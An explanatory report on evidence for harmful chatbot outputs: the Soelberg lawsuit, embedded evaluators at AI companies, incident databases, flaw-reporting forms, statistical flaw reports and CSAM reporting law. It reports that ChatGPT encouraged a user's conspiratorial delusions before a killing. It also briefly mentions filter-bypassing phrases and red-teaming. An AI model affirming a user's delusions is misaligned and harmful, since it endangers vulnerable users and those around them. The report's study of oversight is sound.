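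In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT, which show the chatbot supporting his delusions that people were conspiring against him. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The Associated Press reported at the time that the public videos contain no conversation about killing himself or his mother, and that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI refused to give the estate the complete chat history.

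The videos are good evidence that ChatGPT encouraged some of Soelberg's beliefs. But he chose which conversations to post, so they can't show what the chatbot said in the rest. In the missing conversations, it might have encouraged him to commit violence, or repeatedly advised him to see a doctor. OpenAI's refusal before a court has ordered disclosure isn't evidence for either possibility, because the account belonged to Soelberg, not his mother, and a company has legitimate reasons not to give one person's conversations to another person's estate. A judge could resolve this by ordering OpenAI to produce the full history and restricting who may read it. The order should also require a record of any deleted chats, because a history with gaps could look complete.

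### Outside experts inside the companies

Some outsiders now have access without a lawsuit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to what Anthropic's own employees have. METR is the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

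OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Each organization has an agreed area of work and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners makes oversight of the companies look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank can't end the examination by withdrawing from an agreement. METR's access, by contrast, depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

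A company's right to redact can matter as much as an evaluator's right to publish. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR had seen the evidence and could still publish its conclusion, but readers had to trust its judgment. For this arrangement to work, a report should at least disclose how much the company removed, what kind of information it was, and whether the evaluators agree that the remaining text is a fair account.

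Embedded experts could help in a dispute over a single answer if their agreement covered such disputes. Suppose the company in the toothache case says it searched its logs and did not find "twenty". An expert with access could check how thorough the search was and whether the logs for that evening were complete, then report the result without publishing anyone's conversation. But as announced, neither agreement gives users or their families a right to ask for such a check.

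## What incident databases and flaw reports accept as evidence

A user who can't see a company's logs can still report a harmful answer to a public database or to the company. An incident report describes harm that has happened, and a flaw report describes behavior that could cause harm. Databases and companies have very different rules about what evidence a report needs.

### How a report becomes a public record

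The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm linked to AI systems. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other published source, and the database invites submissions even from people who doubt that the event qualifies. Human editors then decide whether the source describes a new incident, belongs with an existing one or falls outside the database's scope.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. One source can be enough. The guide ranks official documents first, followed by independent reporting with clear sourcing. Editors may use a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it, but they should avoid untraceable screenshots.

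If the user with toothache read "twenty" but took two tablets, the answer would usually not count as an incident, because nobody relied on it. If a pharmacist stopped the user just before they swallowed twenty, it could count as near harm.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor works mostly without people. It belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it takes events from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and passes them to OpenAI's models:

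1. GPT-4o mini removes events that seem unrelated to AI harm. GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) and unrelated events.
2. The models classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong with the new one.

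The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. If a company used its log to disprove a story three weeks after it ran, the correction could therefore appear as another incident.

The AIAAIC Repository covers "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". It started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became a public resource, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Its submission form, AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires the submitter's real name and links to trusted coverage or research. The form doesn't require the AI system's name, and it has no separate field for the user's question or the system's answer.

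| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the event | Anyone, including the editors | Anyone | Software that scans the news |
| Source needed | At least one adequate source, normally public | Links to trusted coverage or research | News articles |
| Who checks it | Human editors | Reviewers, using a user guide | Language models |
| Duplicates | Editors add the source to the existing record | Not explained on the form | Software groups similar summaries |
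| Doubtful claims | Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly", and may later reclassify or remove the record | Not explained on the form | The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles |
| Original output | Kept if the stored source quotes it | No field for it on the form | Not collected separately from the news |

None of the three is set up to authenticate a chatbot's answer. Atherton and McGregor state that the AI Incident Database records allegations and doesn't rule on every factual claim.

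The OECD's automatic labels also need to be read carefully. OECD's *ChatGPT Search Hallucinates and Misattributes News Sources* (2024) is labeled an "AI incident", but the explanation beside one of its articles describes the harm as "potential rather than realized". The label may reflect how most of the articles were classified. OECD's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* is also labeled an incident, because people suffered legal penalties and lost privacy. ChatGPT may have worked as intended there, so the monitor's incident total can't be used as a count of AI failures.

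### From a chatbot's answer to a database entry

In 2022, a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, posted an exchange in which they had asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematical properties of lists. ChatGPT's reply, as the user copied it, included a book called "Introduction to the Mathematics of Lists" by Peter J. Cameron and a link to Cambridge University Press.

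The AI Incident Database keeps the post, with the question and answer, as *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022). It groups the post with other reports of invented references under *Incident 464*. That record lists OpenAI as the developer, ChatGPT's users as the people harmed, and November 30, 2022 as the date.

A reader can check whether the reference is false by looking for the book in a library catalog and trying the link. But the reader can't confirm that ChatGPT produced it, because the post gives the answer as text that anyone could have typed. The date doesn't help much either. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the date probably marks the start of the problem rather than the time of this exchange.

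The other reports make the user's account much more believable, but they don't show how often ChatGPT invented references. Under the October 2026 guide, editors might not accept this answer as an incident unless someone had relied on it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* is a stronger record. It concerns an article that the technology news site Ars Technica retracted in February 2026 because it contained AI-generated quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the software library Matplotlib. The record links to five sources, including the editor's retraction, so readers can rely on the publisher's own admission that it published false quotations generated by an AI tool.

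According to the record, an author said he had mistakenly used an AI paraphrase as direct quotations. Without the ChatGPT transcript, nobody else can tell whether ChatGPT presented its words as exact quotations or the author misread a paraphrase.

According to the same page, people can submit "variants", which are new cases with the same system, causes and harms as a known incident, even if no one has reported them elsewhere. If the database already listed an incident in which this chatbot's dosing advice poisoned someone, a second victim could add their own case without waiting for a newspaper to cover it.

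### What twelve reporting systems ask for

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The table shows some of them, with the researchers' own form, also called FLARE-AI, in the last row.

| Form | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports? |
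|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form, on the platform Bugcrowd | 7 | 4 | No |
| AIAAIC | 10 | 9 | No |
| Anthropic's security form, on the platform HackerOne | 9–20 | 5 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 19 | 7 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 28–45 | 18–20 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 53 | 15 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 17–30 | 6 | Yes |

A report form can have many fields and still omit the details developers need. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its exact version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. A developer who doesn't know which version or access route to test could try in good faith to reproduce the fault and fail.

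FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether somebody could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether the report involves sexual abuse material showing children. The answers determine which fields appear next. Reporters can add several kinds of evidence:

- a session identifier, which the developer can use to find the conversation in its log
- steps for reproducing the flaw
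- statistics that support the claim
- files, each with its own description
- whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to

The session identifier is probably the most valuable of these for an answer that appeared only once. But all this evidence is optional, because Longpre and colleagues did not want to discourage reporters, who had asked for short forms. The companies receiving reports had asked for detail.

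The form also has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. Academics had pointed out that a subtle falsehood may do little harm to one person but a lot when millions receive it.

FLARE-AI produces a file that reporters can download and send to several developers and databases at once. It doesn't store the report by default, so reporters must keep their own copy and the original evidence.

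Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Their sample report describes an easily reproduced attack that extracts part of a model's weights. It rates the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" without giving a number of tries.

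### Reporting a rate

Longpre and colleagues define the reproduction field in their comparison as instructions for "reliably replicating the issue". A reporter can't write such instructions for a failure that depends on a rare random draw, but can instead give the rate at which the failure occurs.

An earlier proposal makes room for this. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, set out a standard flaw report with different evidence for different flaws. A report of a security vulnerability would include a working demonstration. A report of a hazard would include examples, the files needed to repeat the test, and a statistical argument that the flaw is real. For the earlier test of the toothache question, that report could contain:

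- **Result:** the chatbot recommended twenty tablets in three of 3,000 new chats, a rate of 0.1%, with a plausible range of 0.02% to 0.29%
- **Method:** the exact question, model version, settings and dates, and a number of tries chosen in advance
- **Scoring:** the rule for counting an answer as dangerous, and who applied it
- **Files:** all 3,000 answers, with the identifiers of the three failures

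The company can test this claim even though it can't predict which answer will fail. If it generated 30,000 answers under the same conditions without a failure, that would contradict the report in a way that one correct answer wouldn't, because even the lowest plausible failure rate would produce about six failures. Such a result would mean that either the original test was wrong or the system had changed.

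A user who has seen the answer only once can't estimate a rate this way. In an honest report, the user would state that the answer appeared once and did not return in, for example, 20 further tries, and give the time and session identifier.

Organizers tried statistical flaw reports at Generative Red Team 2, a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. Participants received documents describing the model's intended use, then submitted statistically valid reports of flaws. An independent panel settled disputes. Outside such events, the company that receives a report usually decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

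### Software bugs and the side effects of medicines

Many AI reporting forms borrow from computer security. Someone who finds a software vulnerability normally sends the maker a proof of concept, which is code or a set of steps that reproduces the fault. The maker runs it, repairs the software and runs it again to check the repair. Organizations such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University help when a flaw affects several companies. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure greatly speeds up repairs.

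This approach suits AI flaws that repeat, such as a phrase that reliably gets past a filter. It also protects companies from invented reports. But an engineer who follows the steps in the toothache report will almost certainly see "two" and may close the case. This gives reporters a reason to look for contrived prompts that always fail, while rare failures in ordinary use go unfixed.

In medicine, by contrast, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accept reports without proof of cause, because doctors can't ethically give a patient a drug again to see whether it caused their liver failure. International guidelines set four minimum requirements for a report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction.

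Doctors sometimes learn from repetition. If a rash disappears when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when they start again, the drug is a likely cause. If the rash doesn't return, the first report still counts as evidence, and the regulator looks for similar reports from other patients.

One common method compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one medicine with how often it appears in reports about all the others:

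reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here, a is the number of reports that link this medicine to this reaction, and b is the number that link it to other reactions. The numbers c and d are the same counts for all other medicines. Under a widely used screening rule, a ratio of at least 2 is a possible warning if there are at least three reports and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

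Suppose an AI registry holds 10,000 reports, 200 of them about one week's version of a chatbot. Dangerous doses are the subject of 12 of those 200 reports (6%) and 98 of the other 9,800 (1%). The rate for that version is six times as high, which is a strong reason to investigate it.

Now suppose the reports name only the chatbot. All its versions together have 4,000 reports, including 50 about dangerous doses, and other products have 6,000, including 60 about dangerous doses. The ratio falls to 1.25 and the warning disappears. European medicine regulators face a similar problem with biological drugs, whose quality can vary between batches, so they ask for the batch number as well as the brand. An AI registry would need the exact version for the same reason.

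Several reports can be convincing together even if each is weak evidence alone and nobody can repeat the fault. An article in the AI Incident Database describes an evening when ChatGPT malfunctioned. One Reddit user posted a reply that repeated "and it is" until it filled the response. Another had asked for a picture of a dog and received a cat. OpenAI confirmed the fault, having begun investigating at 6:30 p.m. and identified the problem by 6:47 p.m.

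The medical approach has its own weaknesses. A reporting ratio can't give a failure rate because it doesn't show how many people used the system without trouble. A news story can also prompt many reports about an old fault. False reports are a bigger risk for AI than for medicine, where many reports come from health professionals. Anyone could send a registry a dozen edited screenshots in an afternoon. The registry could accept single reports but, before publishing a warning, ask the company to check the matching log entries.

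### When keeping a copy is a crime

Saving the output, the first step in most advice about evidence, may be a crime if an AI system has produced a sexual image of a child. Sending the image to a reporter or a database may be one too. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases, a term for offenses that don't depend on what the person intended. US federal law generally requires that the person knew what they had, but wanting to document a fault is not a general defense. A narrow defense covers someone who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets nobody else see them.

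The law on fully synthetic images varies by country. In England and Wales, it covers computer-made images that look like photographs. Courts there have treated saving a copy as "making" an image, a more serious offense than possessing one.

Someone who encounters such an image should not take a screenshot, compute a hash or forward it. They can write down the time, the product, the account and any conversation identifier, then contact the police or a specialist organization, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. These organizations, or a lawyer, can advise on any copy the device has already saved.

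Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this material. Google's security program redirects reporters to a separate form for illegal content. FLARE-AI blocks the ordinary report and directs reporters to the authorities.

Child-safety experts suggested two separate reports. The authorities would receive the detailed evidence, including the prompts, and FLARE-AI would receive only a notice that a named model had produced such material. Some wanted to remove the free-text boxes from that notice, because even a detailed description might be illegal to distribute. Developers could learn quickly that a model had a problem, but would have to get the details from the authorities or their own logs.

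Apparent child sexual abuse material can still be preserved lawfully as evidence. US online services must report it to NCMEC when they become aware of it, and must preserve what they reported for a year. In US criminal cases, the material stays in the custody of the government or the court, where the defense's experts can examine it and test whether an image is authentic without anyone distributing another copy.

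Outsiders can't safely measure how often a model produces these images, because each failure during testing could create another illegal image. In November 2025, the British government proposed allowing authorized AI developers and child-protection organizations to run such tests. Without that permission, estimates of the failure rate have to come from companies' records and the authorities.
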